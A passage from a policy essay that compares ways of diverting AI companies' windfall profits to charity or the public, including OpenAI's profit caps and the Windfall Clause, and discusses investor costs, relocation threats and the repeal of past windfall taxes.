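| Design | Charity's total at forecast profits | Charity's total at ten times the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's old caps, with the escalator | nothing | $3,901 billion |
| One ceiling, indexed to inflation | $148 billion | $4,673 billion |
| Windfall Clause | nothing | $35 billion |
| The Foundation's shares and warrant | $130 billion | $1,300 billion, plus about $330 billion of warrant shares |

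The Windfall Clause would raise almost nothing from a company earning several times as much as any company ever has, because its 20 percent rate starts at $1.5 trillion in annual profits. Capturing a substantial share of profits below that level would require lower thresholds.

The old caps do surprisingly well at ten times the forecast, but only because the money arrives early. If the same $5 trillion came five years later, from 2036 through 2045, the escalator would cut the charity's total from $3,901 billion to about $328 billion. The single inflation-indexed ceiling would still provide $4,630 billion, making it the best of these designs for the charity if it survives. But in the high case it takes more than 90 percent of the profits from holders, so they would have strong reason to fight it.

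### Investors, borders and repeal

Investors will pay less for a company if its largest profits would go to someone else. The company in the earlier example is worth $850 billion because it has a 10 percent chance of distributing $8.5 trillion. If a law took half of all distributions above $2 trillion, the company's value would fall to $525 billion. To raise $122 billion, as OpenAI did earlier in 2026, it would have to sell about 23 percent of itself instead of 14 percent. It could still raise the money, but its founders, staff and earlier investors would bear much of the cost.

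Some projects wouldn't go ahead at those prices. How bad that is depends on whether one thinks AI companies are currently investing too little or too much. Losing the projects is partly a benefit if extra spending mainly speeds up a dangerous race, but if it mainly builds useful services, the public gives up those services for money it might never receive.

A company can also threaten to leave. Obsolete notes that OpenAI executives raised the possibility of leaving California if the restructuring failed when they spoke to the Wall Street Journal, but Altman said he had told the attorney general that OpenAI would make no such threat. Moving would have been difficult because charity law still protected the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's staff and data centers were mostly in the United States. A new company could choose its jurisdiction more freely.

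Norway takes 78 percent of the profits from oil production, but oil fields, unlike AI companies, can't move. A tax on AI sales to a country's customers would be harder to escape than a tax on AI companies based there. *The Windfall Clause* argues for a private promise because a contract follows the signatory across borders and its money can go to people in any country, while most tax revenue stays with the government that collects it. The paper would allow both a tax and a private promise, and suggests that the clause could give companies relief if the combined burden passed a reasonable limit.

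Governments also abandon taxes. The United States introduced a windfall profits tax on crude oil in 1980 and repealed it in 1988. The tax had raised about $80 billion, before counting its effects on other taxes, instead of the $393 billion originally projected, mainly because oil prices had fallen. Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies' digital services in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. An AI tax would be exposed to the same pressure from any government whose companies paid most of it.

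Alaska made such a policy harder to repeal by paying residents directly. It puts part of its oil income into a permanent fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state has cut the dividend at times, including by about half in 2016, but politicians who do so face voters who know exactly how much they lost. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's residual had never received a payment, and most didn't know they had anything to lose.
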